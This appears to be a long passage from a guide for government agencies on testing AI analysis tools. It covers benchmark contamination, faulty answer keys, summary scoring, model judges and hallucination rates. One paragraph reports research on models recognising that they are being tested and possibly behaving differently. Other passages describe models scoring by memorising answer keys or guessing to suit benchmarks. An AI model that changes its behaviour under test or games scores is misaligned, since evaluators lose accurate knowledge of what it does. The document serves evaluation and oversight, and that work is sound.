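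According to the draft, automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and fit badly when a task is subjective, changes quickly or involves a person working alongside the system. By that standard, automated testing suits finding a fact in one report but not drawing a conclusion from conflicting reports about Velmark, because experts may differ, next week's reporting may change the answer, and an analyst will challenge the tool's answers along the way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from government bodies in ten jurisdictions including the United States, adds that automation can push testers towards whatever a machine can easily score. An agency could then end up with a score of 92 percent on 500 fact-finding questions without having tested how well the tool handles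 conflicting reports.

Several of the Princeton researchers whose reliability tests appeared in the previous section responded to NIST's draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praises the draft's structure but objects that a procedure built around accuracy misses too much. It asks NIST to require repeated runs, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. It also recommends rewording questions and recording the model's stated confidence.

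NIST does not appear to have published a final version. The International Network still linked to the January draft in its guidance, which it completed in July 2026 according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on a draft of AI 200-2, a broader framework for assessing AI systems, and in November it released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. Agencies can use AI 800-2 now but should expect details to change. They will also need other help with writing questions, since the International Network's guidance covers only the use of existing tests.

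### Contaminated questions and wrong answers

Contamination can raise a score even if the model has seen only a paraphrase or translation of a question, which ordinary searches for matching text will miss. Li and colleagues cite audits that found leakage of 1 to 45 percent in popular question-answering benchmarks, with leakage increasing over time.

A faulty reference answer usually lowers a model's score by marking a correct response as wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems, gives models real bug reports and checks their repairs with automated tests. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had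 tests that rejected correct repairs. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

That is 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the whole set. OpenAI looked only at problems that models often failed, so the rate among the other 362 is probably lower. A model that repaired every bug properly could still have failed on up to 82 problems, while one that had memorised the expected repairs would have passed. Wrong reference answers can therefore make contamination worse, because a model can score higher by remembering the answer key than by solving the problem.

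Test questions can contain errors even in mathematics, where reliable answers should be easier to write. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Its second version, from June 2026, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) cites a review of 24 benchmarks that found significant flaws even in common ones. An agency whose analysts write questions between other duties should assume that some of its reference answers are wrong.

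Errors in the reference answers especially distort measurements of confidence. Suppose a tool marks 100 answers as 95 percent certain and 95 of them are right. If 8 percent of the reference answers are wrong, the testers will mark only about 87 as correct, and a well-calibrated tool will look overconfident. The Princeton researchers found this effect in a customer-service benchmark. When they used only problems with verified answers, almost every model scored better at predicting its own failures.

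Testers can find many errors in the reference answers by rechecking questions where several tools agree with one another but not with the reference answer. They should also recheck a random sample of the passes, because if they look only at failures, every correction will raise the score.

### Keeping the questions useful

The basic protection against contamination is a held-out test set, which the tool's makers never see. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre. Experts prepared the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely circulated ones (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). NIST (2026) has also started a voluntary programme that tests models on data it keeps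 private.

Test questions are hard to keep secret. The supplier receives every question that testers send to a model on its servers, so the agency needs either a contract that forbids the supplier from keeping the text or a copy of the model on its own network. Staff can also spoil a test set without leaking anything, if they keep adjusting the tool's instructions until they fit those 500 questions. To guard against this, the agency can give one set of questions to the staff who adjust the tool and keep a second set for people who do not.

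Agencies should also replace questions on a schedule, for example a quarter of the set every three months, so that no question lasts more than a year. They should replace a question sooner if someone outside the test team has seen it or if new reporting has changed the answer. They can also drop questions that every tool answers correctly, but should keep a few to detect a sudden failure. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so testers should compare scores from different months using only the questions that both tests share.

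The replacements can come from recent reporting. An analyst can write two questions about a new report the day they read it, before any model could have trained on it. For a classified report, the model's training is a smaller risk than the tool's own document store, where someone may soon file a summary containing the answer. The second expert still needs to check new questions, though a weekly deadline makes it tempting to skip this step.

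Test questions should look like ordinary requests, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. For example, it might search more thoroughly, or decline to answer when it would normally guess. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues tested whether models can recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. Newer models may well be better at this. The study did not establish how much recognising a test changes a model's answers.

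Test questions should resemble real requests, because a tool may respond differently to questions it recognizes as tests. An analyst is more likely to type "anything new on the northern yard since the fire?" and then ask a follow-up than to ask "According to Report B, on what date were cranes visible?" Testers can reuse real requests, including their typing errors and missing context, and send them through the normal interface during working hours. To check whether the model can distinguish test questions from live requests, they can give a separate copy a mixture of both and ask it to sort them. They should also compare how often the tool searches, hedges and abstains in each group. If it abstains on 4 percent of test questions but 1 percent of similar live requests, its test score probably does not describe how it behaves with analysts.

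## Scoring the accuracy of written analysis

Testers mark the tool's answers against reference answers, which is simple when a question has one answer. If the reference answer is that a satellite detected cranes moving at Velmark on 20 April, and the tool gives that date, its answer counts as accurate. A short program can do most of this marking once testers have decided what counts as a match, such as whether to accept "late April" for 20 April or "about 40 ships" for 43. They should decide this before they see any of the tool's answers.

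A summary makes many statements and leaves out many more, so marking the whole summary right or wrong omits most of what a reader needs to know about it.

### Recall and precision

Testers usually score a summary on two measures. Recall is the share of the key facts that the summary includes, and precision is the share of its statements that are correct. To calculate them, an expert lists the key facts, and a marker splits the summary into separate statements.

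For the question of whether the Velmark yard is working again, the expert might list five key facts:

- A fire damaged the yard in March.
- An agent described a plan to recall the welders in April.
- The agent had only second-hand access.
- Cranes were moving over the main dock on 20 April.
- A newspaper reported on 2 May that a second fire had closed the main dock again.

Suppose one tool writes: "After the March fire, the yard recalled its welders. Satellite imagery from 20 April shows cranes moving over the main dock, where work on a frigate has resumed." This summary makes four statements. Those about the fire and the cranes are right. The one about the welders is wrong because their return was only planned, and the one about the frigate counts as wrong here because no report mentions a frigate. Two of the four statements are right, so precision is 50 percent. The summary contains two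 of the five key facts, so recall is 40 percent.

Another tool writes only: "A local newspaper reported on 2 May that a second fire had closed the main dock again." Its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 20 percent.

A tool can get high precision by writing very little, and high recall by copying out every report. Testers therefore often combine the two measures into a single score, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The frigate summary gets an F1 of 44 percent and the newspaper summary gets 33 percent. But a manager who read the frigate summary would think the yard was back at work, whereas a reader of the newspaper summary would know that its main dock had reportedly closed again. F1 ranks the two summaries the wrong way round, partly because it gives the second fire no more weight than the first.

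### Lists of key facts at TREC

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests of search systems organised by NIST, has a retrieval-augmented generation track in which systems search a collection of documents and write an answer from what they find. TREC scores the answers against lists of key facts, called nuggets, and gives some nuggets more weight than others. *FreshStack* (2025), a benchmark of technical questions, defines a nugget as a core concept or atomic fact that a response must contain, and traces the idea to earlier methods of marking summaries. People used to write the lists by hand, which was slow. Software called AutoNuggetizer now does much of the work, and *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) reported the software's first results.

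*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes how scoring software extracts short facts from all the documents marked as at least related to the request. The software labels a fact "vital" if a full answer must include it, and "okay" if it is helpful but not essential. A language model, GPT-4.1, then judges whether each answer supports each fact fully, partially or not at all. The main score, strict vital recall, is the share of vital facts that the answer fully supports.

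An expert at an agency might mark three of the Velmark facts as vital: the cranes, the second fire, and that bringing back the welders was only a plan. The frigate summary fully supports only the first and the newspaper summary only the second, so both score 33 percent. That is fairer than the F1 result, but it still doesn't separate the misleading summary from the useful one, because recall doesn't penalize false statements. The score also depends on how complete the list of vital facts is. If the people who drew up the list from the documents missed Report C, no tool would lose marks for leaving out the second fire.

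### Counting omissions and serious errors separately

Testers can deal with this by also counting serious errors. An error is serious if it would lead someone who relied on the summary to a different conclusion from someone who had read the reports. For example, leaving out the second fire is a serious error, but leaving out the day of the week it happened is not.

The table shows invented results for two tools that each summarised 100 files with eight key facts per file.

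| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 95% |
| Precision | 94% | 96% |
| Summaries with a serious omission | 2 | 9 |
| Summaries with a serious false statement | 3 | 4 |

Tool Y has better average recall and precision than Tool X, but an agency that chose it on those scores alone would probably be buying the wrong tool. Tool Y left out 40 key facts and Tool X left out 80, but many more of Tool Y's omissions changed the conclusion. Tool Y misled readers in up to 13 out of 100 summaries, compared with up to 5 for Tool X.

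Omissions should be counted separately from false statements. An analyst can often catch a false statement by opening the cited report, but nothing in the written analysis shows that a fact, such as the second fire, has been left out. Two people should independently judge how serious each error is, because this part of the marking requires the most judgment.

### RAND's test of claims about policy reports

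Many errors in written analysis are partial, such as a summary that gets the finding right but drops the caveat. RAND, an American research organisation, built a benchmark to measure how well language models notice such errors. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave the models claims about published research reports and asked how truthful each claim was. The models chose among six categories instead of true or false, so the researchers could see how they handled unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions. Overall accuracy was between 48 and 54 percent.

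The researchers had hoped AI could write the claims, but it had trouble producing complex ones, so people and AI wrote them together. The people had to make substantial corrections to the AI's work.

RAND's summary does not name the categories or the systems. *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a commentary on the report that Pascal published but ChatGPT wrote, names both. An agency should check its details against the full report before using them. The commentary lists the categories as explicitly true, true by inference, partly true, contradicted, unsupported, and a matter on which the report presents different positions. According to the commentary, the test used 240 claims from 14 reports. Ordinary retrieval scored 48 percent, and a system that received long stretches of text directly scored 53 percent. GraphRAG, which searches a map of the people, things and links mentioned in the documents,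 scored 54 percent. The gap between 48 and 54 percent is about 14 claims, which is too small to show that GraphRAG is better.

According to the same commentary, accuracy rose to between 75 and 80 percent when the researchers merged the six categories into two. This made the task easier but did not improve the systems. One claim about teachers was that several signs of stress had all increased by a statistically significant amount. GraphRAG marked it true, but an expert marked it partly true because the report did not describe one of the increases as significant. RAND suggests trying newer reasoning models and other ways of retrieving text, but does not report that either helped.

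The scores of 48 to 54 percent are for labelling other people's claims, so they do not mean that half of a tool's summaries would be wrong. Someone guessing among six equally common labels would be right about 17 percent of the time. RAND also tested the systems without adapting them to the task. However, Abdurahaman and colleagues recommend adding claims that span several documents, which are closer to what an intelligence analyst has to judge.

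### Rating drafts against the tradecraft standards

Recall and precision do not measure whether a draft describes its sources properly or considers other explanations. Directive 203 requires both, and ODNI's rating scale describes what a poor, fair, good or excellent report looks like on most of the directive's standards. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing ask how anyone could verify that a language model complies with the directive.

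John Borek and Seth Marcotte used the ODNI scale to compare Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with human analysts. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgments. They did best at analysing alternatives, explaining relevance and arguing clearly. The university's summary doesn't include scores, the human analysts' results or the number of raters, so the size of these differences is unclear.

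The pattern is plausible, and it should worry a manager who reads only finished drafts. The manager can tell from a draft whether its argument is clear, but would have to go back to Report A and find the note about the agent's second-hand access to see that the draft overstates its evidence.

Ratings on this scale also depend on who does the rating. In a University of Melbourne experiment published in 2019, 15 people used a slightly adapted version of the scale to mark 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 0 when raters disagree about which reports are better and 1 when they agree completely. The correlation was 0.37 for a single rater, which researchers conventionally call poor. It was 0.61 for the average mark of three raters, just inside the "good" range, and 0.90 for the average of all 15. One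 standard, on the use of visual material, caused much of the disagreement. Without that standard, the correlation for three raters was 0.76, almost as high as for six raters with it.

The raters had studied the humanities at postgraduate level and had marked essays, but they had never used the scale and trained for only two hours. Intelligence officers might be more consistent, although real reports are harder to mark than short exercises. The result still suggests that an agency shouldn't rely on a single reviewer to compare two tools.

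Three raters can also agree on a high mark for a report that is wrong. Under the standard on accurate judgments, raters decide only whether a judgment is unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, which they can do without knowing what happened. A report that stated clearly and without qualification that Velmark had reopened could get full marks on that standard even if it had not. Some raters in Melbourne complained that the scale rewarded headings and neatly separated information even when the content was weak, and language models produce headings easily.

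### Comparing tools with people

A score of 60 percent is hard to interpret unless you know what people would score on the same task. In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator, compared a model with people in this way. The model is now far out of date, but the design of the comparison is still worth copying.

Amazon Web Services ran the trial for ASIC from 15 January to 16 February. Meta's Llama 2 model and human writers both summarised public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Five ASIC employees marked the summaries without being told that AI had written some of them. The human summaries scored 61 points out of 75 and the AI summaries 35, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024).

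The assessors' comments explain the gap better than the totals do. interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good* quotes several of them from the trial report. One AI summary missed the submission's central point, and another took recommendations from an attachment and presented them as the submission's own. In one case the AI added analysis that was not in the document, while the human summary recorded only that the submission did not mention ASIC. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee that the AI's work "wasn't misleading, but it was bland", but Amazon's draft report said that some summaries were misleading. The total score of 35 out of 75 cannot resolve this disagreement, though a separate count of serious errors would have.

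The trial had other weaknesses. The team spent only one week adjusting the model and its instructions, which ASIC thought had probably made the model perform worse. Three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected an AI trial, so they may have recognised the AI's summaries by their wordy style. An agency repeating the trial could put every summary into the same format and length, then ask the assessors at the end to guess who wrote each one. If they guess well, their marks may partly reflect their opinion of AI.

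No newer government trial with blind marking like ASIC's appears to be public. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarised asylum interviews for British caseworkers in 2024. Specialists checked every summary before the caseworkers saw it, and removed 9 percent because they were inaccurate or had missing information. That figure does not separate the inaccurate summaries from the incomplete ones. Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, and a sample of their decisions was similar in quality to those of a comparison group. The pilot cannot show how the faulty summaries would have affected decisions, because the caseworkers never saw them.

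In 2024, Britain's Behavioural Insights Team compared two reviews of research evidence on the same subject, one written by people alone and one with AI's help (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, 2025). The AI-assisted draft took 27.5 hours to revise and the human-only draft 18.25, according to PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports but who won* (2025). Because there was only one review of each kind, the difference could easily come from the people involved.

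The human review cited 20 sources and the AI-assisted review 22, but only four appeared in both. If testers had used the human list as the answer key, the AI-assisted review would have scored 20 percent for recall and 18 percent for precision. Yet the Behavioural Insights Team judged both sets of sources credible, and two of the three conclusions in each review were similar. A tool scored against a list of key facts from one analyst's report can therefore lose marks for finding different but equally good evidence. Markers need to be able to credit a relevant fact that is missing from the list, and to add it to the list used to score every other tool.

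K4DD's *AI and Rapid Evidence Reviews* (2026), a more recent pilot for the British foreign ministry, found that AI tools were useful early on, when researchers were forming ideas, but were little help with complex questions.

### Using a model to mark the answers

Marking a thousand summaries by hand takes weeks, so testers often use a language model as the judge. They give it the question, the key facts, the tool's answer and the marking rules, and it returns a verdict in seconds. TREC, for example, has used GPT-4.1 this way.

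The judge makes mistakes too. It has to decide whether a claim matches a source, and RAND's systems scored 48 to 54 percent on that task, though choosing only between pass and fail is easier. In another RAND project, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote that the accuracy of their automated grader needed more rigorous study.

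Some of an AI judge's mistakes are systematic. It may give higher marks to longer answers, to the answer it reads first, or to answers from a model like itself. Testers can check for these biases by padding some answers with harmless text, swapping the order of two answers, and repeating part of the marking with a judge from another company. If the marks change, something other than accuracy is affecting them.

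Even without these biases, the judge's pass rate usually differs from the tool's true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains the error with two quantities. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. To measure them, people mark a random sample of the tool's answers and compare their marks with the judge's. Suppose they mark 200 answers and find 140 right and 60 wrong. If the judge passed 133 of the 140 and failed 42 of the 60, its sensitivity is 0.95 and specificity is 0.70.

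Suppose the judge marks 1,000 new answers, of which 700 are correct. It passes 95 percent of the correct answers (665) and 30 percent of the 300 wrong ones (90), for a total of 755. The tool therefore appears to be 75.5 percent accurate, when its true accuracy is 70 percent.

Testers can work backwards from the observed rate with a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation for model judges:

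true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.755 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.455 ÷ 0.65 = 0.70.

The correction matters most when an agency compares tools, because this judge's errors make weak and strong tools look more alike than they are. A tool that is really 60 percent accurate scores 69 percent, so the true gap of 10 points between it and the 70 percent tool shrinks to 6.5. The judge overstates the accuracy of any tool below about 86 percent and understates it for any tool above that. A perfect tool would score only 95 percent.

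The formula gives unreliable results when the judge is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying it indiscriminately, because the corrected figure's uncertainty grows quickly as the denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) shrinks. Halving the denominator makes the variance of the corrected figure about four times as large. A judge that passes right and wrong answers equally often has a denominator of zero, and its marks contain no information about accuracy.

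The result also depends heavily on the human-marked sample. If the specificity were 0.60, the same observed 75.5 percent would mean a true rate of about 65 percent instead of 70. Specificity can change when the tool changes, because a newer model may write more convincing wrong answers. The agency should therefore have people mark a fresh sample for each tool and after any major update to the tool or the judge. Two people should mark each answer and settle their disagreements before the agency uses the sample to test the judge. The judge's sensitivity means little if people disagree about which answers are right, as the analysts who checked GeopoliticalQA often did.

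Some tests don't need a judge. Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, starts with a set of known facts and generates documents from them, so that a program can compare each answer with the original facts. Roig tested 33 models this way. The method suits questions such as how many welders worked at Velmark, but such a program can't easily detect whether a paragraph gives a weak source too much weight.

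### What the scores leave out

Experienced analysts may object that good analysis can't be reduced to a number. A useful assessment might show that everyone has been asking the wrong question about Velmark, or that two dull reports matter a great deal when read together, and a list of key facts written in advance would give no credit for either insight. The evidence partly supports this objection. Raters in Melbourne complained that a report could score well without answering the question it was set, and the human summaries in Australia did better partly because they picked up nuance. Scoring can also do harm if staff adjust a tool until it mentions every listed fact and its drafts become longer and less useful.

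But the objection does not apply equally to every part of a draft. Whether the dock closed on 2 May and whether the summary mentioned it are matters of fact. An agency that refuses to score such facts will not know whether its tool is getting worse. Testers can score the factual parts on every test question, and experts can judge the rest on a sample.

A small sample would do. An agency could mix 30 AI drafts a month with human drafts of similar length, all unlabelled. Three reviewers would rate each draft's reasoning and say whether they would have signed it. In Melbourne each rater marked 16 reports a day. At that rate, three ratings of 30 AI drafts would take nearly six person-days, and an equal number of human drafts would take about the same again. Complex reports would take longer. The testers should then compare the reviewers' ratings with the automatic scores for the same drafts.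 If drafts with high recall keep getting poor reviews, the lists probably contain the wrong facts, and the experts who wrote them should find out what the reviewers were looking for.

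## Counting claims the sources do not support

The tool correctly claimed that the navy paid for the repairs at Velmark, but it cited a report about welders. Marking answers against a reference will not catch this error, because the claim is true. To learn how often a tool makes claims its sources do not support, testers have to compare each claim with those sources.

### False, absent or wrongly cited

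A claim is false if it does not match what happened, and unsupported if it appears nowhere in the documents, though it may still be true. Citing a real report that does not support the sentence is a separate error. The table gives examples from the Velmark file, assuming that the agent in Report A was lying about the welders.

| Sentence in the draft | True? | Supported by the file? | Supported by its citation? |
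|---|---|---|---|
| Cranes were moving over the main dock on 20 April (Report B) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cranes were moving over the main dock on 20 April (Report C) | Yes | Yes | No |
| The navy paid for the repairs (Report A) | Yes | No | No |
| The yard planned to recall its welders (Report A) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Work on a frigate has resumed (Report B) | Unknown | No | No |

An agency can fill in the last two columns today using only the file, but it may have to wait months to fill in the "True?" column, and may never complete it.

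Researchers use the word "hallucination" for failures in any of these columns, so a published rate means little without its definition. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates factuality (agreement with reality) from faithfulness (agreement with the material the model received). Testers should also separate unfaithful claims that contradict a source from those that don't appear in it. "The yard recalled its welders" misstates Report A, and an analyst may remember it as part of the report.

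### Checking a summary claim by claim

Suppose a tool writes: "An agent reported that the yard planned to recall its welders in April, and cranes were moving over the main dock on 20 April, so repairs had probably begun (Reports A and B)." Testers can check this sentence in four steps.

Testers begin by splitting the sentence into single claims: the agent's report of a plan, the moving cranes, and the conclusion about repairs. If they drop "an agent reported" or "probably", they test a stronger claim than the tool made. The split also affects the error rate. If only the conclusion is unsupported, the rate is one in three, but a tester who counts the cranes and their date as two claims gets one in four. Testers should therefore write down the splitting rules and apply the same ones to every tool they compare.

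Next they find the cited passage. A citation may point to a 40-page report, and a checker who misses the right paragraph will mark a good claim as unsupported. Checkers can also mark a bad claim as supported if the passage stops just before a caveat, such as the note about the agent's poor record. The conclusion about repairs needs Reports A and B together, so the rules must let two sources jointly support a claim. If the cited passages don't support a claim, the checker should search the rest of the file before deciding that nothing there does, because the claim may only have the wrong citation.

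Then a person or a model judge decides whether the passage supports the claim. Close paraphrases are fairly easy to judge. Inferences are harder, and two analysts could reasonably disagree about whether a planned recall and some moving cranes make it probable that repairs had begun. A model judge can also rely on knowledge from its training. If it learned there that the navy pays for repairs at Velmark, it may mark that claim as supported even though the passage does not contain it.

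*The FACTS Leaderboard*, by Google researchers (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), compared one such judge's verdicts on answers about images with those of human annotators. The annotators confirmed only about 63 percent of the contradictions the judge reported, and the judge found about 78 percent of the contradictions the annotators had marked. Checking text against text may be easier, but an agency should measure its own judge's error rates before trusting the count of unsupported claims.

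Counting is the last step, and padding can distort it. A tool that adds "Velmark is a shipyard" and ten similar supported statements to each summary will have a lower share of unsupported claims without removing any. Testers should therefore also report the number of unsupported claims per summary. A tool can also score well on citation accuracy, the share of citations that support their sentences, by citing only its safest sentences, so testers should report that score alongside the share of claims that have a citation.

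### How small rates add up

Even if only 2 percent of a tool's claims are unsupported, more than half of its summaries can contain at least one unsupported claim. If each of 40 claims in a summary has a 98 percent chance of being supported, and the chances are independent, the probability that all 40 are supported is 0.98^40, or about 45 percent. For 95 percent of such summaries to have no unsupported claims, the tool's sources would need to support about 99.87 percent of its claims, which allows one failure in roughly 780.

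Errors are rarely independent in practice. If 2 percent of claims are unsupported, a 40-claim summary contains 0.8 unsupported claims on average. If these always came in groups of four, perhaps because the tool had misread one report and built on the mistake, only 20 percent of summaries would contain any. The same claim-level rate can therefore describe a tool that puts small errors in most of its summaries or one that occasionally writes a very bad summary. Analysts would handle these tools differently, so testers should also publish the share of summaries with no unsupported claims.

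### One result, several hallucination rates

Tests with short answers have a similar problem with definitions. The invented tool from earlier sections got 430 of 500 questions right and 50 wrong, and declined 20. A vendor could report any of three correctly calculated figures as the hallucination rate: the wrong answers are 10 percent of all questions, 10.4 percent of the 480 the tool attempted, and 71 percent of the 70 it did not answer correctly.

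*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the definition that gives 71 percent. It asked models 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no documents or search and were told to answer only if confident. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right, which includes wrong, partly right and declined answers.

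When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 on its high setting and Grok 4 were the most accurate models, at 39 percent. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81 percent, so it answered about 49 percent of all questions incorrectly. Grok 4's rate was 64 percent. By this measure the invented tool, at 71 percent, looks worse than Grok 4, although it gets 10 percent of its own (much easier) questions wrong and Grok 4 got about 39 percent of the benchmark's wrong. The rate can also rise when a tool improves. If the invented tool correctly answered 15 of the 20 questions it had declined, its rate would rise from 71 to 91 percent with the same 50 errors.

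A model with a low rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26 percent, but it answered 16 percent of the questions correctly and about 22 percent wrongly. Jackson and colleagues therefore use an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and runs from −100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero at launch, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points.

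Newer models have been more accurate. On one undated results page from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, at 57 percent, and a version of Grok 4.20 has the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 percent. On a later Artificial Analysis page, the lowest hallucination rate is 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B. The name suggests a very small model, which probably reached that rate by declining to answer almost every question it didn't know the answer to. Artificial Analysis now labels the benchmark version 1.1, so the launch figures may not be comparable with the latest ones.

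Google's FACTS suite reports accuracy but not a hallucination rate. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the part closest to an analyst's work, FACTS Grounding, which tests long answers based on a supplied document. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the original version had 1,719 examples and three model judges, which checked each answer first for eligibility and then for support in the document. Without the eligibility check, a model could score well by saying very little and so avoiding unsupported claims.

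Cheng and colleagues published results for a second version, with better judges, in December 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on grounding with 74.2 percent. GPT-5 scored 69.6, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0 and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1, each with a margin of error of two or three points. Gemini 3 Pro led the suite overall because it was much better at search and at recalling facts, so an agency that chose by the overall score would have picked a model worse than its predecessor at keeping to a document. Google built the test, and its models took three of the top four places for grounding.

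These scores are for whole answers, so they look worse than claim-level rates. If each answer contained 15 claims and each claim had a 98 percent chance of being supported, about 74 percent of answers would have no unsupported claims, which matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. The benchmark does not report how many claims the model's answers contained.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

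Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations come partly from the tests used to evaluate models and partly from how models learn. An obscure person's birthday, for example, follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it once or never can't work it out. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong immediately after that training.

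Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in those cases. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while declining to answer scores zero. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth might give some.

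Experimental results support part of this argument. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that training with rewards that do not penalise guessing often makes models give more wrong answers in other subjects. Adding a reward for well-judged confidence improved both accuracy and confidence estimates. However, the study concerns training rewards and does not establish how much of the hallucination in commercial models comes from developers trying to raise benchmark scores.

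Kalai and colleagues propose to keep the existing benchmarks and change the marking. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 and 9 points when it is 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

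Suppose the invented tool has a cautious version that gets 400 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 90. With t at 0.75, the original scores (430 − 3 × 50) ÷ 500, or 0.56, and the cautious version scores (400 − 3 × 10) ÷ 500, or 0.74.

| | Original tool | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 430 / 50 / 20 | 400 / 10 / 90 |
| Accuracy, all questions | 86% | 80% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 2% |
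| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 10.4% | 2.4% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 71% | 10% |
| Score with t = 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Score with t = 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Score with t = 0.9 | −0.04 | 0.62 |

An agency that looked only at accuracy would buy the original, even though, at a threshold of 0.9, it does worse than a tool that never answers.

Giving a tool access to search does not remove the incentive to guess, because the model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing useful. The remedy treats every error as equally bad, and it suits short answers better than summaries, where a tool can hedge or leave out a detail. Leaving a doubtful claim out of a summary is a form of abstention, and it lowers recall.

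Instructions may not be enough either. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. AA-Omniscience gave models similar instructions, and GPT-5 still got almost half of the questions wrong. Neither set of instructions stated a numerical penalty, so these results do not test the full proposal.

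Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. They are replying to the claim that hallucination is mathematically unavoidable, which would make a penalty for it seem pointless. Cossio describes a proof that any language model will hallucinate on some set of questions and right answers. Kalai and colleagues and the proof can both be right, because the proof counts any output other than the single correct answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know".

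### Setting the penalty and the price of declining

Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty to the harm a wrong answer does, but they consider this impractical for a public benchmark, whose makers don't know who will use the model or for what. An agency knows this at least roughly, so it can start by comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the benefit of a right one. If a right answer saves an analyst 20 minutes and a wrong one takes an hour to find and correct, the penalty should be 3 and t should be 0.75.

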